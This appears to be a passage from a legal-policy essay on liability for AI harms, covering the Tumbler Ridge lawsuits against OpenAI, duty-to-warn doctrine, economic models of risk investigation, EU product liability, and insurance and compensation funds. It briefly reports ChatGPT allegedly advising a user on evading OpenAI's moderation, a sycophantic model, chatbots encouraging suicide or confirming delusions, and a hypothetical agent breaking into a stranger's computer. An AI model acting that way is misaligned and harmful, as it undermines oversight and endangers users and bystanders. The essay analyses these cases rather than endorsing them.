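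Joshi also expects OpenAI to claim immunity under Section 230, a federal law that protects internet companies from liability as publishers of other people's material. She argues that it does not apply because ChatGPT composes its own answers. She has a good point, since the law does not cover material that a company helped to create. OpenAI has also raised a free speech defence, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her objection. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) reports that a survivor filed a separate federal suit in August 2026.

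### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to warn

In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, the killer in the Tumbler Ridge cases, after she described scenarios involving gun violence. Its staff debated whether to tell the police, and the company decided not to. She later opened a second account. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in the small Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, then five students and an educational assistant at her former school, and finally herself.

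Seven families sued OpenAI in California in April over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting. Thirty more people who had been at the school followed in September, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), and British Columbia sued later that month. The families call the attack an "entirely foreseeable result" of OpenAI's design choices, CBS News reports in *OpenAI sued by families of school shooting victims in Canada's Tumbler Ridge*. The province alleges that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, overruled safety staff who wanted to call the police. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) notes that this claim relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*. No court has yet decided whether it is true.

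OpenAI first responded that the suits belong in Canada because they involve British Columbia's policing, mental-health care, gun rules and schools, as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. Witnesses there would also have to say what the police would have done with a warning. That question is a serious difficulty for the plaintiffs wherever the case is tried, because a warning would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

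OpenAI also denies that it had any duty to warn. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), it says it does not have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. That duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976). A student in Berkeley told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's supreme court held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning her or the police.

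The comparison with a therapist favours OpenAI in some ways. A therapist knows the patient, is trained to judge threats and sees relatively few people. OpenAI has more than a billion users, and the public accounts of Van Rootselaar's messages in June 2025 describe scenarios of violence, not a threat against a named person. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its reviewers had seen no "credible and imminent planning", which was its standard for calling the police.

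A broad duty to warn would also produce many false alarms. Suppose reviewers find 10,000 accounts a year whose owners discuss violence in a worrying way, and ten of those owners will later attack someone. Reporting them all would give the police 999 harmless people for every attacker. If experienced staff could narrow the list to 100 people and still include five of the attackers, one report in 20 would be right, and calling the police would look much more reasonable. The plaintiffs' best argument is that Van Rootselaar was in this smaller group, because staff had singled out her account and, allegedly, recommended reporting it.

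OpenAI adds that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It says her use fell by over 90 per cent after she complained about a newer version and said she would switch to another AI model. The safeguards therefore seem to have had some effect. But each refusal also means that the software had detected a request it should not answer, and the total does not include harmful requests that it did answer. Bot Mutiny also cites a *Mother Jones* report that ChatGPT advised her on avoiding OpenAI's moderation.

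Some of the plaintiffs' claims may not depend on a duty to warn. American courts are generally reluctant to hold people liable for failing to prevent someone else's crime, but they are much more willing to do so if those people helped create the danger. In *Weirum v. RKO* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to find him forced another driver off the road and killed him. California's supreme court held the station liable because its contest had encouraged the reckless driving. The plaintiffs can similarly argue that OpenAI added to the danger if ChatGPT encouraged Van Rootselaar or helped her plan. If it mostly refused, their case depends much more on OpenAI's decision not to call the police.

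The claim that OpenAI aided and abetted the attack looks weaker, at least under the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Smith & Wesson*, because nobody suggests that OpenAI wanted the attack to succeed. Altman's public apology for not alerting the police is more relevant to negligence. It suggests that the company came to regret its decision, but a jury would have to judge it by what staff knew in June 2025.

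The judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, had not ruled on OpenAI's motions by early December. On 3 December she refused to keep the quoted chats entirely secret, allowing redactions only for weapons instructions and references to third parties. The two sides still have to settle what happens to the complete logs. Outsiders will be able to compare the warning signs in the chats with each side's description of them, though the order does not bear on liability.

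### Suits by state attorneys general

Some American states have avoided many of these difficulties by suing under consumer-protection law. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found long identical passages in the complaints. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not.

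Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June. In September, a federal judge sent the case back to state court, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026). The judge did not rule on whether Florida's accusations were true.

Consumer-protection claims usually concern what a company told the public, so a state can try to show that OpenAI's assurances were misleading without proving that the company should have foreseen a particular death or that ChatGPT caused it. OpenAI's internal warnings would still matter, because an assurance looks much worse if the company had reason to doubt it. But a developer could defend itself against such a claim by describing the dangers honestly, even if it did little to reduce them.

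## Who should pay for harms nobody could predict

When a developer says it did not foresee a harm, it may mean that it never looked, or that looking would have revealed nothing. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released its flattering version of GPT-4o, but it could have written one. But a developer that published a model's weights in 2023 could not have tested the model with scaffolding invented in 2025.

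The law can give developers a reason to look for harms they are able to discover, but when a harm was undiscoverable, it can only decide who bears the loss. Many harms fall in between, because a developer could have found them with enough money or effort. Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Causation and Forseeability*, therefore suggests a test of "expensive foreseeability", which would excuse people from liability only for risks that were too costly to anticipate. Courts that require only that the general category of harm be foreseeable will seldom reach this question, though it can arise when a new category of harm appears.

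### When it pays a developer to look

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) analyses how liability affects a company's decision to find out about the risks it creates. The following example simplifies Shavell's model and uses invented figures. Suppose a new AI model has a 10 per cent chance of containing a hazard that would cause $100 million of harm. A $30 million safeguard would prevent all of the harm, and a $2 million study would show for certain whether the hazard exists.

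If the developer does nothing, the expected harm is $10 million. Installing the safeguard without knowing whether it is needed costs $30 million. If the developer does the study and installs the safeguard only when it finds the hazard, the expected cost is $2 million plus 10 per cent of $30 million, or $5 million. Looking is therefore the cheapest choice for society. It would be worth paying for a study as long as it cost less than

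p(h − c)

where p is the chance that the hazard exists, h is the harm, and c is the cost of the safeguard. In the example this comes to $7 million. (The formula applies when installing the safeguard blindly would cost more than the expected harm.)

The developer will compare only the costs that it has to pay itself, and these depend on the law.

| Rule | Developer's cost if it doesn't look | Developer's cost if it looks | Does it look? |
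|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Negligence, with a duty to investigate | $10 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Liability only for known risks | $0 | $5 million | No |
| No liability | $0 | $2 million | No |

If developers are liable only for risks they know about, they have a reason not to look for risks. A developer that studies the risks may have to buy a $30 million safeguard, while a competitor that never looks spends nothing and avoids liability because it didn't know.

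A duty to investigate solves this problem only if courts define it carefully. *Learning by Negligence* (Goeschl and Pfrommer, 2015) reports Shavell's finding that negligence works well if courts ask what the company would have done after making every worthwhile inquiry. It works less well if they judge the company by what it actually knew, or by what everyone knows after the harm.

Judging developers by what is known afterwards can make them search too hard for hazards. Suppose the study costs $5 million and the safeguard would still leave $40 million of harm. Doing the study would then cost society $12 million on average, compared with $10 million for doing nothing. But if courts blame any developer that lacked the safeguard when the hazard turns out to be real, a developer that does the study expects to pay only $8 million, because installing the safeguard frees it from liability for the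 remaining harm. It will therefore pay for the study even though society would be better off without it.

### Why a company may prefer not to know

Shavell's result assumes that a strictly liable company expects to pay for all the harm it causes. But many victims of AI misuse will never learn that a model was involved, or won't be able to prove which one. If the developer in the original example expects to pay for a share s of the harm, not looking costs it $10 million × s, while looking and installing the safeguard still costs $5 million, so it will look only if s is more than half.

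Ramakrishnan points out that a study can also make the company more likely to lose in court, because it gives plaintiffs evidence that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger. That knowledge may also expose the company to punitive damages, which are added as punishment. Suppose victims could prove their case two-thirds of the time without the developer's study and every time with it, and that the safeguard would prevent only $80 million of the $100 million harm. The developer then expects to pay $6.7 million if it skips the study and $7 million if it does the study, so it saves money by skipping it, even though society would be $3 million better off if the developer did the study.

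Strict liability does not remove this incentive, and Ramakrishnan thinks it may strengthen it. He gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If someone uses a published model for a cyberattack, the victims will struggle to prove which model it was, whereas if the model runs on the developer's servers, there will be a log. A strictly liable developer may therefore find it legally safer to publish, although publishing is more dangerous. Under negligence, the developer would at least have to consider that a jury might find the decision to publish careless.

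Duties to disclose can have a similar effect. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) note that requiring firms to reveal what they know about their products' risks gives them less reason to investigate those risks.

As one remedy, Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that failed to take reasonable steps to discover a harm, or failed to hire independent evaluators. In the original example, doubling the damages for developers that had not looked for the harm would make it worthwhile to look for it and install the safeguard whenever s was above 30 per cent, instead of 50. Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes would be enough, and wants the law to require investigation directly, with outsiders checking the work. The European and Californian duties to assess catastrophic or systemic risks are a start, but they leave out most ordinary misuse.

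### Risks that no study could reveal

If no study could reveal the hazard, the developer in the example can either install a $30 million safeguard against an expected harm of $10 million or go without it. It should go without the safeguard, even if it is liable for the harm. But liability would add $10 million to the expected cost of releasing the model, so the developer might raise its prices, buy insurance or not release the model.

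Whether strict liability leads to better release decisions depends on who benefits from the model. Suppose a release would cause $10 million in expected harm, earn the developer $8 million, and give the public another $5 million in benefits that the developer could not charge for. Society would gain $3 million overall, but a strictly liable developer would lose $2 million and cancel the release. If the public gained nothing extra, cancelling would be the right decision, and a developer with no liability would wrongly go ahead.

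Even this effect requires some foresight. Ben-Shahar explains that liability cannot deter someone who thinks the chance of harm is zero. But people may know that an activity is likely to go wrong without knowing how, and liability can then discourage the activity as a whole. Developers of general-purpose models are in this position, and can plan for some harms without knowing what they will be.

Some risks become visible only after many people have used a product. Goeschl and Pfrommer cite a study claiming that more than half of the drugs approved by American regulators had serious side effects that the trials missed. In their model, people decide whether to use a new technology that may be dangerous, and if enough of them use it, everyone learns whether it is. Strict liability can deter so many people from using it that nobody finds out. Goeschl and Pfrommer show that a well-designed negligence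 rule does better when early use is worthwhile only for what people learn from it. When some early use is worthwhile even without that learning, strict liability can produce the same knowledge.

When nobody could have predicted a harm, the first victims' injuries reveal the risk to everyone else. Lee's *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk* considers whether companies should be immune from liability to these victims. She finds that strict liability gives a seller a reason to test too much in secret, so that it can fix or withdraw a harmful product before the public notices. It also gives the seller a reason to test too little, in case a whistle-blower leaks a bad result. Immunity can remove both distortions, but it leaves the victims uncompensated. Courts would also have to decide which harms were unknowable, which is hard because a company that never looked for a harm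 can also claim that nobody could have known about it.

### Asbestos, antibiotics and "unknowable" dangers

American courts have already faced this question with older products. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), workers and their families sued asbestos manufacturers for failing to warn them. The manufacturers argued that nobody could have known of the danger when they sold the asbestos. New Jersey's supreme court ruled that this was no defence to strict liability, even if true.

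The court thought that manufacturers could spread the cost better than victims could, and that arguments about what scientists might have known decades earlier would confuse juries. It also reasoned that what scientists can discover at any time depends partly on how much the industry spends on safety research. Asbestos was an odd product for settling the question, since company documents show that some manufacturers knew about the danger by the 1930s.

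The same court retreated two years later in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), a case about an antibiotic that had permanently discoloured a young girl's teeth. It held that a drug company has to warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about, and limited *Beshada* to the circumstances of that case. But it required the company to prove that the information had not been reasonably available, because the company was in the best position to know.

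An electrician who had worked around asbestos in a naval shipyard brought the case of *Anderson v. Owens-Corning* (1991). California's supreme court allowed manufacturers to defend against failure-to-warn claims by showing that the risk was neither known nor knowable from the best scientific knowledge available at the time. The judges did not want strict liability to make manufacturers the insurers of everyone who used their products. Ramakrishnan notes that the same court returned to this concern in 2012, when it doubted that manufacturers could insure against "unknowable risks and hazards".

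In terms of the earlier example, *Beshada* is strict liability. *Feldman* and *Anderson* come close to negligence with a duty to investigate, as long as courts treat a risk as knowable when a sensible study would have revealed it. If courts count only what scientists have already published, developers can benefit from not publishing what they know. Independent scientists could study asbestos and antibiotics, but what they can learn about an unreleased AI model depends largely on its developer. *Feldman*'s rule on proof therefore suits AI well. A developer would have to show what it looked for and why it could not have found the danger, which would be hard without records.

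### Europe's development-risk defence

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. But it keeps a development-risk defence, which frees a manufacturer from liability if scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect.

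The defence depends on the most advanced knowledge anyone could have obtained, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance or that of its industry. In a 1997 case on the old directive, the EU's top court added that the knowledge must have been accessible. Its adviser, Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, gave the example of research that a scientist in Manchuria had published only in Chinese, which a European manufacturer could hardly have been expected to find.

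An English court narrowed the defence further in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). Doctors had given patients blood infected with hepatitis C when the risk was known but nobody could test individual bags for the virus. The judge held that the defence covers unknown risks but not a known risk that cannot be detected in a particular product. If courts apply this reasoning to AI, a developer that knows its model sometimes invents medical advice could not escape liability by showing that no test would have revealed a particular piece of invented advice.

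The new directive also makes the defence harder to use over time. The manufacturer must show that the defect stayed undiscoverable for as long as the product was within its control, which includes being able to send updates. A developer that hosts its own model could not rely for long on what scientists knew at launch.

However, the directive covers only some kinds of loss, such as death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property. It does not cover money lost to fraud. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Member states can withhold the development-risk defence under certain conditions, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old directive, so a victim's rights may depend on where she lives.

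### Leaving the loss where it falls

The simplest answer is to let victims bear their own losses from harms nobody could have predicted. The developer is no more to blame than the victim, and a lawsuit would give part of the money to lawyers and expert witnesses. Many victims already have health or home insurance, which pays without a trial. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, argued in 1881 that the law should leave accidental losses with the people who suffer them unless shifting them to someone else has a clear benefit.

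The victim of a chatbot-assisted stalker may never have used the chatbot, while the developer chose to release it and earned money from it. Spreading the loss can also have a clear benefit. If 80 people each lose $100,000, some of them will be ruined, but the same $8 million shared among 800 million users comes to one cent each.

*Liability law and uncertainty spreading* (Franzoni, 2015) shows that a company is not always the best party to bear an uncertain loss. Strict liability is better when harms are unconnected and victims dislike uncertainty at least as much as the company does. Negligence is better when many people suffer related harms, as they might if a popular model had a hidden flaw, because strict liability would then leave the company with one very large bill instead of a steady stream of small ones. This argument only addresses who can best bear uncertainty, and a legislature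 might still think it unfair to leave the loss with people who had no choice about it.

### Ball's case for contracts

Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, would let businesses decide by contract who pays for many of these harms. AI systems would negotiate terms for each commercial customer, based on how risky its use was. A developer might promise to cover millions of dollars in losses for a florist, but much less for a hospital. In return, the law would shield the developer from tort claims. Ball thinks customers would be better off knowing in advance what they would receive than relying on the uncertain outcome of a lawsuit. He also thinks lawmakers could set minimum terms, as they do for insurance.

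Contracts have an advantage for unpredictable harms because they can cover a loss without naming its cause. A developer and a florist can agree that the developer will pay for the first $5 million of damage from any malfunction, even if neither can imagine how the florist's AI agent would do that much damage. Still, somebody has to price this promise, and Ball recommends contracts mainly for harms the parties can foresee. He accepts that they would not work well for catastrophes, such as a pandemic that began with AI-assisted research.

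A reader of Ball's essay objected that the hardest cases involve people who have no contract with the developer. Ball suggests that contracts could provide for compensating bystanders, but Jane Doe had no part in the agreement between OpenAI and her ex-boyfriend. The reader added that the terms a bystander would accept depend on what tort law would give her if she refused. So although contracts may be a good way to divide losses between developers and deployers, strangers still need the right to sue.

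### Weil's strict liability and punitive damages

Weil wants strict liability so that victims don't have to identify a precaution the developer should have taken. In a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that negligence law cannot cover harms from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", because a court could not identify a reasonable step that the developer failed to take. His proposal would cover these harms and give developers a reason to be cautious about releasing a model they don't understand.

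Weil also thinks most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters so large that no company could pay for them, so the threat of having to pay gives companies little reason to prevent them. He therefore proposes punitive damages in cases where a smaller harm came close to becoming such a disaster, even if the developer was not malicious or reckless.

Suppose releasing a model carries a 10 per cent chance of an accident that does $10 million of damage, and a separate one-in-10,000 chance of a related catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $100 million. If nobody can collect that money after the catastrophe, a court could collect it after the accident instead. The punitive damages would be

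D = qH / a

where q is the chance of the catastrophe, H is the harm it would do, and a is the chance of the accident. In this example, D is $1 billion. A developer facing a 10 per cent chance of paying it would treat the catastrophe as a $100 million cost.

This is clever, but somebody has to estimate q, the chance of catastrophe. The right award is $100 million if q is one in 100,000 and $10 billion if it is one in 1,000. The experts and forecasters who tried to estimate such risks disagreed by similar factors. An award of $1 billion for a $10 million accident might also be unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely be much more than nine times the victim's compensation.

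Developers might also learn to prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil concedes this in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, but replies that the size of an award should depend heavily on how closely the accident is connected to the larger risk, so that companies gain most from precautions that reduce both. Juries would have to judge that connection too. In a commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute, he agrees that existing law does not adequately deter very large harms but argues that changes in doctrine could fix this.

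### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability for misuse would make developers pay for building useful models. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. He doubts that any court would, or should, make the developer pay for the theft merely because its model taught well. If a developer had to pay whenever someone misused information about safe doses of a medicine, it might have its model refuse to answer such questions, even though most people who ask need to know.

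He also disputes Weil's claim that negligence law cannot deal with unpredictable behaviour. He argues that releasing a model can itself be careless if too much risk remains, even when no further safeguard exists. Pennsylvania's supreme court accepted a similar argument about medicines in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), holding that a company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows or should know is too dangerous for anyone to use. This partly answers the concern that courts do not treat a decision not to build a system as a reasonable precaution. A jury would still have to weigh the danger against all the benefits of a general-purpose model, which will usually favour release.

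Under Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction doctrine, a plaintiff could take her case to a jury by showing that the model had clearly malfunctioned, without further evidence of carelessness. A court might define a malfunction as behaviour that would be a crime or intentional tort if a person did it, or as behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety. His examples include a chatbot that encourages suicide or confirms a psychotic user's belief that his mother is plotting to kill him. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove it had been careful.

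The doctrine would help victims who cannot afford experts or find independent ones, since many of the people who understand these models have worked for the companies that make them and may own shares in those companies. It would help victims of misuse less. If a fraudster asks for a polite letter from a bank and the model writes one, the model has worked as intended. The fake psychological reports about Jane Doe are a harder case, because a jury might expect a safe chatbot to refuse to diagnose a named person.

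Ramakrishnan's other argument for negligence concerns companies that could not pay for all the harm they might cause. Under strict liability, a company that would go bankrupt either way has no reason to make a disaster smaller. Under negligence, it has some reason to take more care, since a careful company may owe nothing. He illustrates this with a developer that has $5 billion in assets, could cause $200 billion of harm, and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns add each programme's cost to the expected loss.

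| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total cost to a strictly liable developer | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

A strictly liable developer would choose the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is far better for society. A negligence rule would improve matters if a court treated the advanced programme as reasonable care, because the developer would then pay $50 million for that programme and escape liability, instead of expecting to pay $60 million with the basic one. But if the court required the comprehensive programme, the developer would do better to stay with the basic one and risk bankruptcy. On Ramakrishnan's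 figures, then, a negligence rule seems to help somewhat, but not enough. He reaches a similar conclusion about liability in general, and wants the government to regulate such risks in advance.

### AB 316 and the SAFE AI Act draft

California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

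AB 316 bars developers from using "the AI did it" as a defence, but it does not create strict liability. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do, and argue that someone else was at fault. The law's practical effect may be small, since Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. They have all argued that they took reasonable precautions. OpenAI did plead "unforeseeable use" in the Raine case, but that argument is about the user's behaviour, and AB 316 still allows it.

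The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would go further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The rule would protect bystanders whom Ball's contracts might leave out, and it fits AI agents best. If a company's agent broke into a stranger's computer while trying to finish a routine task, the developer almost certainly would not have intended the break-in, so the rule would apply.

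The word "unintended" would be harder to apply to misuse. When a stalker asks for a humiliating report and gets one, the developer did not intend the harm, but the model did what its user asked. A court could reasonably read the word either way, so Congress would need to specify whether it refers to the developer's intentions or the user's. The draft is not law, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

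### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

A victim who wins in court still needs a defendant that can pay. Compulsory insurance would provide money for damages, and insurers might also require tests or charge more for dangerous models. Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk by Weil describes insurance requirements that would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. A small company with a harmless model would then need little coverage.

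Insurers would have difficulty pricing harms nobody can predict, because they normally rely on past claims. Insurance can also weaken a company's incentive to investigate risks. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) models a company that may face higher costs if it studies its product and finds it dangerous. If the company remains ignorant, it can buy insurance at the average price and avoid that uncertainty. The effect depends on companies disliking risk, so it may be weaker for the largest developers. Insurers could counter it by covering only AI models that have been properly tested.

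Insurance also has limits. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research showing that patients who win malpractice claims typically receive no more than the doctor's policy covers. For larger harms, Ball suggests a collective scheme like the one for American nuclear power. Each operator insures its plant privately, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a shared pool of roughly $16 billion. This gives each company a reason to care about its competitors' safety. But AI developers are fewer and less alike than nuclear reactors, and a catastrophe could easily cost more than any pool they could fund.

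A compensation fund can pay victims without deciding who was careless or what anyone could have known. The United States has had one for vaccine injuries since 1986, paid for by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. Ramakrishnan cites research that credits the scheme's protection from lawsuits with reviving vaccine production. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* argues for a similar fund for AI. A yearly levy of $1 on each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users would raise $1 billion, enough to give 10,000 people $100,000 each.

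A compensation fund would be harder to run for AI than for vaccines. A vaccine programme can list recognised injuries and when they usually appear, but a general-purpose model can contribute to almost any kind of harm, and claimants would still have to show that it did. A fund that paid everyone defrauded by a well-written email would soon run out of money. It could begin with deaths and serious injuries where records show that a model played a substantial part, though this would exclude many people harmed by models running on private computers.

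A flat levy would also charge careful and careless developers the same amount. The fund could correct this by paying victims promptly and then suing any developer that had not reasonably searched for the danger to recover the money. Victims would then not have to wait while experts argued about whether the harm could have been predicted.
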